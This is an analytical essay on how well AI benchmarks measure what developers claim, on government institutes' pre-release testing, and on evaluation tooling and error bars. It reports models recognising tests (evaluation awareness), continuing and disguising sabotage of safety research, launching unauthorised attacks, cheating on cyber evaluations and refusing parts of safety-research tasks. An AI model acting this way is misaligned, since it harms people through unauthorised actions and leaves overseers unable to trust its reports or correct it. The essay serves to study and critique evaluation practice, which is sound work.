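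In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell fast players that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The timer may be accurate, but speed at sudoku is poor evidence of intelligence.

To get from an ability to a claim about a model, a benchmark's designers and users have to take five steps:

1. Name the ability, such as mathematical reasoning.
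2. Define it, including what it leaves out. Here it might mean solving problems that take several steps, with numbers of any size.
3. Choose tasks that represent everything in the definition.
4. Score the answers, for instance by comparing each one with a key.
5. Claim only what the tasks and the scoring can support.

A model could score 95% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with correct answer keys and a working grader, and still be unreliable at the calculations in an engineering report. Contestants sit AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. If the model makes mistakes with long, awkward numbers, its developer would be wrong to claim that it can be trusted with those calculations, even though the score is correct. *Measuring what Matters* uses AIME to make this point about sampling. The developer could add problems with harder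 numbers or make a narrower claim.

### The academic critique

This criticism predates ChatGPT. In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues objected to treating benchmarks as tests of "general" ability, because any benchmark is a limited set of particular tasks. *Measuring what Matters* builds on their definition of a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability.

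The review began with 46,114 conference papers, most of them published between 2020 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 by hand and answered 21 questions about each. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% included some tasks because the data were easy to get.

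These percentages are rough because the reviewers often had to use judgement. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and anything published after 2024. It is good evidence about how academics build benchmarks, but only indirect evidence about the tests in a 2026 launch announcement.

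The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks. They should define the ability they want to measure, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity.

Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the review, has tried to measure validity statistically. His master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from two existing ways to estimate abilities from many benchmark scores. Psychologists' factor models treat each score as the product of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. They ignore the size of the language model, which strongly predicts almost every score, so the main "ability" they find is largely size. Computer scientists' scaling laws link performance to size, but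 the version Kearns examines ignores measurement error and fits the available benchmarks too closely.

Kearns's model combines the two, using size to help predict a model's abilities and those abilities to predict its scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this removed the dominant factor that stood in for size and gave better predictions for benchmarks it had not been fitted to. A developer could in principle use such a model to check whether a mathematics benchmark reflects the same ability as others. Outsiders would struggle to apply it to frontier models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes.

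### Patches that pass the tests

In March 2026, METR measured how far one common reading of SWE-bench Verified is from the truth. On that reading, a model that scores 60% can resolve 60% of the issues in real open-source projects. None of the work discussed above measures this gap for a particular claim.

METR recruited four active maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and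 gave their main reason.

Because maintainers' decisions vary, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from the automated tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 33%. Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's coding standards, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The gap was about the same when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

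The sample covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 tasks, but the models' pass rates on these tasks were close to their rates on the whole benchmark. The 68% acceptance rate is less certain because it is based on only 47 human patches, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap is therefore real for these projects, but it could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points.

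METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be almost 20%, so the result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that many of the tests are too strict.

The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run, and the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study also does not show whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with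 a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were state of the art at their release.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Readers may draw too broad a conclusion from a SWE-bench Verified score. On ARC-AGI-3, the developer and the benchmark's maintainer disagreed about how to produce the score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter.

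The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had argued for these two settings five weeks before it launched Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation became too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when both settings were changed, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI's products use the same settings, so the company argued that tests with them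 better reflect real use. This is itself a construct validity argument, because a test that takes away a model's memory may measure something other than its ability to learn a game.

ARC Prize's results support part of that argument. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With the Provider Adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off. The way Astra had to manage its memory evidently accounted for much of its lower performance with the standard harness.

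But the standard harness is still the better basis for comparing companies' models. In its launch post, OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and its table placed the 99.9% beside standard-harness scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's settings, but not that the other models had run without them. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat.

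Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The Strands figure is the company's own claim, and custom harnesses may give a model more help than OpenAI's two settings do. Still, if Opus 5 can also come close to 100% with the right software, Astra's 99.9% is weak evidence that Astra is the more capable model.

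According to TNW, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% result. ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, was more cautious. It called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

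ARC Prize now plans to list both kinds of score on its leaderboard, each clearly labelled. There is moderate evidence that OpenAI's July post prompted this. The Provider Adapter uses the two settings OpenAI had asked for, but ARC Prize doesn't credit the post.

### Partial and complete success on OSWorld 2.0

The scoring rule can change a claim as much as the harness can. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, introduced 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an email that arrives halfway through. The grader checks an average of 27 points per task. The partial score is the average credit a model earns on these points, while the complete score is the share of tasks on which it passes all of them. XLANG Lab treats the complete score as the main result.

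The table shows both scores. The last column, calculated from them, gives the average credit on tasks the model did not finish. The first three rows come from *OSWorld 2.0* and the others from Anthropic. The two groups are not comparable because Anthropic used a later release of the tasks with further fixes.

| Model | Partial score | Complete score | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
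| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |

Almost half of Fable 5.1's partial score came from tasks it failed to finish. Partial credit helps researchers track gradual improvement, but an employer who needs an expense claim filed correctly will care more that the model finished 41.7% of tasks. The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking, since GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but finishes fewer tasks.

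Anthropic printed both the partial and complete scores in its system card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI gave only a partial score for Astra, 72.6%, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. The August release of this subset has 82 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026). OpenAI labels the figure as a partial score in its results table, but in the main text it writes only that Astra scored 72.6%, which readers could easily mistake for the share of tasks completed. Epoch AI charts complete scores instead.

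The gap can be much wider on tasks with many requirements. A typical task in Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark has 56 requirements. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 19.09% of tasks. Anthropic again reported both figures. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Anthropic reported only the average share of requirements met, 85.4% without tools, and said it had used this instead of the strict rate.

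### What developers have adopted

The Fable 5.1 card contains at least a partial example of each of the review's eight recommendations.

| Recommendation | Example in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Lists the skills that GDP.pdf tests, such as combining information from dense documents |
| Measure only that ability | Warns that scores on OfficeQA, a test on US Treasury documents, depend heavily on how the model receives the documents |
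| Choose representative tasks | Uses a random sample of 1,000 of BenchCAD's 17,900 files |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explains that experts corrected 31 problem statements in CritPt, a physics test, and gives the new version its own name |
| Prepare for contamination | Warns that training data may include the abstracts behind ArXivMath, a test of research mathematics |
| Compare models statistically | Gives standard errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science |
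| Analyse errors | Explains why the model's score on the coding test FrontierCode falls when it reasons for longer |
| Justify validity | Argues that ProgramBench tasks resemble practical uses of long-context coding |

Some of these examples are weak, since Anthropic justifies ProgramBench in a single sentence and its main results table gives no uncertainty estimates. Anthropic also doesn't credit the review for any of these practices in the card. One academic who reviewed the study told Bean and colleagues that the recommendations were in some sense well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper, so Anthropic could have learned them from many other sources and may have followed some before the review appeared. The examples are therefore weak evidence that the review had any influence.

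OpenAI's launch post for Astra has fewer such details. Its tables have no error bars, and each figure is the highest score at any effort level, which tends to favour a model that had more attempts. OpenAI did take contamination seriously in cybersecurity. Because Astra might have seen old software flaws in training, the company built a second test from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on this test, compared with 100% on the original.

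OpenAI also reported a rate for Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom TNW cites, found almost no description of this test in the system card, not even the number of questions. Without a definition of what counts as a hallucination, outsiders can't judge what the rate means.

FrontierCode matches a specific critique more closely. Cognition, which makes coding agents, built it around patches that a project could merge without human edits. Project maintainers wrote the tasks, and the grading covers code quality as well as tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both report scores on it, so their testing has moved closer to what METR studied. The link to METR is weak, though, because neither company cites the study when reporting these scores and Cognition had its own reasons to want such a test.

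Even on this test, scores depend on the instructions a model receives. OpenAI ran Astra with an added message that asked for clean, mergeable code and no unrelated changes, and disclosed this in a footnote. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced unwanted edits by Fable 5.1, but reported a score obtained without the instruction. On the larger version of the test, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only 0.9 points, so the difference in instructions could account for the lead.

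OpenAI's GDPval, a set of expert-written work tasks, is also closer to the work that developers say their models can do. OpenAI's tables for Astra don't include it. Anthropic reports GDPval-AA v2, the version that Artificial Analysis runs, on which Fable 5.1 has a rating of 1,853 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,711. These ratings are relative, so they support a claim that one model's work is better than another's, but not a claim that either could do the job. METR suspects that GDPval-AA scores are as hard to translate into practical usefulness as SWE-bench scores.

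### Why developers adopt so little

One possible reason is that these critiques seldom include a corrected score. A developer can't simply subtract METR's 24 points from a new model's result, because that figure comes from older models and three projects. But this doesn't explain OpenAI's choices on ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI didn't publish the 62.7% for ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize released it on the day Astra launched. It also didn't publish the completion rate for OSWorld 2.0, although a run that yields a partial score also shows which tasks the model completed.

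Cost better explains why system cards lack studies like METR's. METR had to pay maintainers to read hundreds of patches, and a developer would have to repeat the work for every new model. FrontierCode avoids some of this expense by having a model check code quality, but the model's judgments may differ from a maintainer's. Cost can't explain why a company leaves out a figure it already has.

Marketing explains those omissions better, since the figures OpenAI left out would have made Astra look less impressive. But the evidence is mixed. Anthropic published scores of 41.7% and 19.09% for its own new model when it could have given only 77.9% and 90.81%. OpenAI had already defended its ARC-AGI-3 settings in July, when its best model scored only 38.3% with them, so it did not invent the argument to justify a near-perfect score. Reporting partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 may also be becoming customary,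 as Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists a self-reported partial score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon too. Marketing is a plausible motive, but a few choices by two main developers are not enough to prove it.

The developers' best reply is that an imperfect measure can still track progress. METR accepts this and says it is not telling people to stop using benchmarks to compare models. The three newest Claude models in the OSWorld table rank in the same order on both scores. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models improved from 7.8% to 62.7% under the harness OpenAI had criticised. Kearns adds that many flawed benchmarks together can estimate an ability better than any one of them.

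The reply works only if a benchmark's faults affect successive models in much the same way, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 show that they don't always. Combining benchmarks doesn't help if they all share a fault, as coding benchmarks would if each relied on automated tests that ignore code quality. Knowing that models are improving also doesn't tell us how good they are. If a model's score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 40% to 60%, it has very probably become better at fixing software, but a project that wants to merge its patches without review still needs to know how many of them its maintainers would have rejected.

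## Working through government AI institutes

Critics who question the construct validity of evaluations usually get access to a model only after its launch, when the developer has already written the system card. A government institute can raise the same objections earlier by testing an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer. To do this, it hires or funds critics, or adopts their methods. It then sends its findings to the developer, which may change its tests, system card or safeguards, or change nothing.

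### From an objection to a system card

One objection to safety tests has made it most of the way from outside critics to frontier developers through government AI institutes. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its good behaviour proves little. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It weakens construct validity, because the test then measures how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

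In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models acting as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the simulated workplace AISI built for these tests using Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in Petri itself.

AISI also checked how models were recognising the tests. It summarised tasks that its staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran them in the simulated workplace, and asked models to tell these runs from the real sessions. The models couldn't do so reliably, so the simulated workplace was convincing. But they could still tell the sabotage tests from real work, because the tasks were recognisable.

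In July 2026 Anthropic printed AISI's findings on Claude Opus 5 word for word in the model's system card. By then AISI was making its tests realistic with newer methods based on joint research with Anthropic and others. The table shows two of its results. The last column gives how often a model picked out the real session when AISI showed it a real session and a simulated copy. Guessing would give 50%.

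| Model | Refused part of a safety-research task | Picked out the real session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.7% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1% | 95% |

Better prompts caused part of the rise since 2025 by raising the figures for every model. They can't explain the differences within the table, since AISI used the same prompts throughout. Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in only 9.8% of cases when nobody asked, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

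The objection has therefore changed AISI's method, and Anthropic's researchers have joined the work. This does not show whether the objection has also changed Anthropic's own tests.

### Who has agreed to what

AISI was testing models before release by early 2024. It gets access through voluntary partnerships with developers, and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft among its partners. Anthropic lets the institute decide what to test. For Opus 5, AISI ran the sabotage tests and three simulated attacks on computer networks. It has also begun to stress-test the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their models internally.

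CAISI, the US institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can be classified.

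OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* stresses that all five companies take part voluntarily and that no law makes CAISI permanent. Meta was not one of the five.

A month later President Trump signed an executive order that gave much of this work to national security agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), these agencies are to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first "trusted partners" receive it. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside can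 catch an error in this government evaluation, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the work.

National institutes also test models together. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to run joint tests and exchange staff. That year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI has since signed agreements with Australia and Germany. An international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue setting out good practice in evaluation.

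This cooperation could multiply a critic's influence, because a method that one institute adopts may reach several others. There is little evidence so far that the cooperation has changed what developers do, but it has kept some American findings public. In July 2026, after US officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, AISI released the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3. That model comes from a Chinese company, so the case doesn't show that findings about American models would be published the same way.

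### What developers changed

A search found no developer document that credits a government institute with changing an evaluation method or a release decision. The search didn't cover every system card, so such a document may exist.

AISI's work may have influenced Anthropic's own safety audit of Opus 5, but the evidence is weak. The audit includes 163 scenarios that begin with real working sessions, which resembles AISI's effort to make tests realistic. However, Anthropic says it chose these sessions because they offered good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work, as judged against the threats in its risk reports. Ideas were also moving in both directions, since AISI had built its simulated workplace on Anthropic's tool.

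Anthropic published AISI's findings on cyberattacks but did not adopt them as its own conclusion. AISI judged that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in its simulated attacks. In its own summary, Anthropic ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5, mainly because of tests that require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In one of these tests, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%.

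Both can be right, because getting through a badly secured network takes different skills from writing a new attack on a browser. AISI's test was also small. Opus 5 completed one of the simulations in eight of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 50% to 95%. The test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models.

Anthropic made a more consequential change with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raising its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", though it still released the models. It cited greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In one such incident at AISI, Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had authorised, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic had that one in mind. If it did, an accident during an institute's test changed a developer's risk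 assessment, which is still different from a developer accepting a criticism of how it tests.

The evidence is much better for fixes to safeguards, the protections that stop people from misusing a model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government researchers received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards that they tried to get around. Their findings informed changes to the company's safeguards. This fits the fixes that Brundage and colleagues credit to both institutes.

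These are changes to the product, so a developer can close a gap that an institute has found and keep using the tests that missed it. Such fixes are probably easier than changes to its testing methods because the developer can reproduce the problem, fix it and confirm the fix without making new results harder to compare with old ones.

The models' behaviour has also changed in line with AISI's findings. In November 2025 AISI reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. By April 2026 it found almost no refusals by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, although the table above shows that both sometimes refuse part of a task. This is again weak evidence of AISI's influence. AISI had revised its tests in the meantime, and Anthropic had sufficient reason of its own to reduce refusals, since AI companies increasingly use their models for safety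 research.

### People and papers

Institutes bring critics and developers' former staff into the same teams. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It has also paid outsiders, funding work by Epoch AI, offering bounties for new evaluations and supporting 60 research projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue their intended goals. This gives critics money and a route to unreleased models, but AISI doesn't mention a developer adopting any of the results in its short summaries of these programmes.

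AISI staff helped write *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmark papers, but their involvement doesn't strengthen the weak connection between the review and Anthropic's practice. The institute had published its own statistical methods for evaluations in spring 2025, months before the review came out, so its staff may have brought those methods to the paper rather than learned them from it.

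Christopher Summerfield, an AISI researcher who worked on the review, also led a more pointed critique, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). It examines research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers or users don't share, and compares this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Several teams announced that their animals had learned to talk. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was largely copying or responding to his trainers.

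Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in work on scheming. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also attribute human motives to models without enough evidence. A single well-documented case can still show that a dangerous behaviour is possible, which is worth knowing even if nobody can yet estimate how common it is.

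AISI's later sabotage tests meet some of these demands. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which AISI published in April 2026, gives rates across 297 scenarios. When the automatic grader reported sabotage in the unprompted tests, people reviewed the cases and found that the grader was wrong and that no model had started sabotage by itself.

In a second test, the model took over a task whose earlier steps already contained sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. AISI warns that models may never encounter this situation in practice, so the result is less direct evidence. But AISI also writes that Mythos Preview "attempts to disguise" sabotage, while admitting that it doesn't know what causes the effect. This wording is close to what Summerfield and colleagues warn against.

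There is no clear evidence that the paper has influenced developers. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 averages about 3,200 investigations per model, gives confidence intervals and uses individual transcripts as illustrations. These practices fit the paper's recommendations, but they are also standard statistical advice.

### How the route fails

Access is voluntary, so a developer can withhold a model. eWeek reports that in September 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing and planned to share it later. AISI could still find problems then, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Outsiders can notice missing tests by comparing system cards. If one card has a section on institute testing and the next doesn't, the developer should be able to explain why.

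An institute with little time or computing power may underestimate a model's capabilities. AISI has found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. It allowed Opus 5 to use 100 million tokens for each simulated attack and still expected that more would improve the results. The 30 days in the executive order are a maximum, so some tests may be much shorter. The institute's access dates would be the clearest sign of a short test. If nobody publishes them, readers can look for a small number of attempts, a cap on computing or a statement that the institute tested an earlier version of the model.

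**Confidential findings.** In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the executive order into effect, and to take down the May announcement of its new agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

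In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST programme found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They also found parts of NIST's own risk framework too vague to use. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that NIST never published the study. Company representatives attended the exercise, so developers may have fixed some of the problems without the public knowing. Outsiders can detect this kind of secrecy by comparing the number of evaluations an institute claims with the number it has published, and asking what happened to exercises that produced no report.

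CAISI's director lasted four days in April 2026. He had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor resigned within months. In November, ABC News reported that the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Two former officials said the government had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while others expect the closer connection to bring more attention and money. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

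Outsiders can see much of this in vacant posts, missing web pages and a publication list that suddenly stops. Pressure on a single finding is much harder to see. The accounts of what officials told CAISI come from unnamed people, so they are less certain than the gap in its publications.

Institutes need companies' cooperation to do detailed work, and some companies cooperate more than others. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Outsiders can find such differences in an institute's description of its methods, and should be wary of comparing companies whose models the institute could not examine equally well.

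Dependence could also make an institute reluctant to publish bad news, though AISI's record is some evidence against this. It has reported finding models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders see only what an institute decides to release. OpenAI has urged the government to give CAISI more money and support, perhaps because it finds the tests useful, because it prefers a civilian tester to the security agencies, or because CAISI has seldom hindered it.

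## Working through shared evaluation software

AISI tests models itself, using a program called Inspect. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Inspect is free for anyone to use and is meant for AI developers as well as academics, start-ups and governments. Outside critics have good reason to improve such software, because its users get a better grader or error estimate with their next update.

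### What the software decides

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an evaluation combines a dataset, a "solver" that gets a response from the model and a "scorer" that grades the response. Each part has default settings that the user can change.

These settings can greatly change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on every task and tries each task five times. By default, Inspect averages the attempts, so the model scores about 60%. A user can instead count a task as passed if any of the five attempts succeeds, which gives 99%, or only if all five succeed, which gives 8%.

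A strict grader can also lower a score below what random guessing would get. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that isn't in the required format. Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute fixed a related problem in Inspect, whose multiple-choice software had been marking correct answers wrong when the answer letter was in bold or in brackets, according to the institute's *Changelog*. Anyone who updates Inspect gets the fix, and some models' scores will rise even though the models haven't changed.

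Other updates can raise or lower scores. Nine days later, AISI changed how one text-matching score counts repeated words. In October it changed the order of text and images in some prompts and warned that results might shift. It released 24 versions between September 16 and October 31, so a developer who reports using Inspect without naming the version has not given others enough detail to reproduce its score.

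### Different tools, different defaults

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is another general-purpose tool. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) draws on its developers' three years of experience with the harness. It lists models' sensitivity to how a test is set up, the difficulty of fair comparisons and poor reproducibility among the main problems in the field.

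OpenAI's simple-evals is much smaller and has a narrower purpose, which is to be open about how OpenAI produced the scores it announced with its models. OpenAI says in *simple-evals* that it may accept bug fixes but not new evaluations, so critics could correct an error but not add a better test. OpenAI stopped updating it for new models in July 2025.

The table shows the default GPQA-Diamond settings that Epoch AI found in four public implementations. The gpt-oss code is also from OpenAI, and openbench is from the chip company Groq.

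| Software | Temperature | System message | Asks for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | 0.0 | None | Yes |
| simple-evals | 0.5 | Depends on the model | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 1.0 | None | No |
| openbench | 0.5 | "You are a helpful assistant." | No |

OpenAI's two tools differ on all three settings for some models, but openbench uses almost the same prompt as simple-evals and the same temperature. Groq may have copied the prompt and temperature, which would be another way for a default to spread.

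For a simple test like this, the differences may not matter much. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but noted that the spread was not statistically significant. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeated the range without that caveat, which made the configuration look more important than the evidence shows.

The scaffold matters much more when a model works as an agent. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It warns that tuning the scaffold to each model risks optimising for the test. A standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, while using a leading commercial product as the scaffold is a better test of what a model can do.

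Anthropic found that if the testing system gives a program a fixed amount of memory with no headroom, a brief spike in memory use can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. It then ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits, to measure the effect on scores.

### Error bars

Statistical uncertainty is a good test of this route because the critics' advice comes as formulas, which programmers can build into a tool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set. The standard error shows how far a score is likely to be from the model's score on that whole set. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is:

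SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 96% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 2.7 points.

The uncertainty in the difference between two scores is larger. If the scores come from separate tests, its standard error is:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For two single runs of gpt-oss that score around 77%, the 95% margin on the difference is about 8 points, so chance could explain the six-point range that Epoch AI found. For two runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified that score around 65%, the margin is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of 11 and 15 points.

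**Questions that come in groups.** The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent. In a reading test, several questions may concern the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions in the same group:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If the model tends to do well on some groups and badly on others, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

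For example, a test might have 100 passages with ten questions each, and a model might get every question right on half of the passages and every question wrong on the other half. The simple formula treats the 1,000 answers as independent and gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The clustered formula gives 5 points, the same as for a test with 100 questions.

Miller calculated both simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the simple one. DROP is therefore about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger.

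Miller works at Anthropic, but he was an outside critic of Meta. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 was one of the few to include confidence intervals. Miller objected that the intervals for the reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta had ignored how the questions were grouped. Others were too wide because Meta had used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on tests that give partial credit.

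A tester can reduce the uncertainty in a score by asking each question several times and averaging the results. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. Repeats alone can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test.

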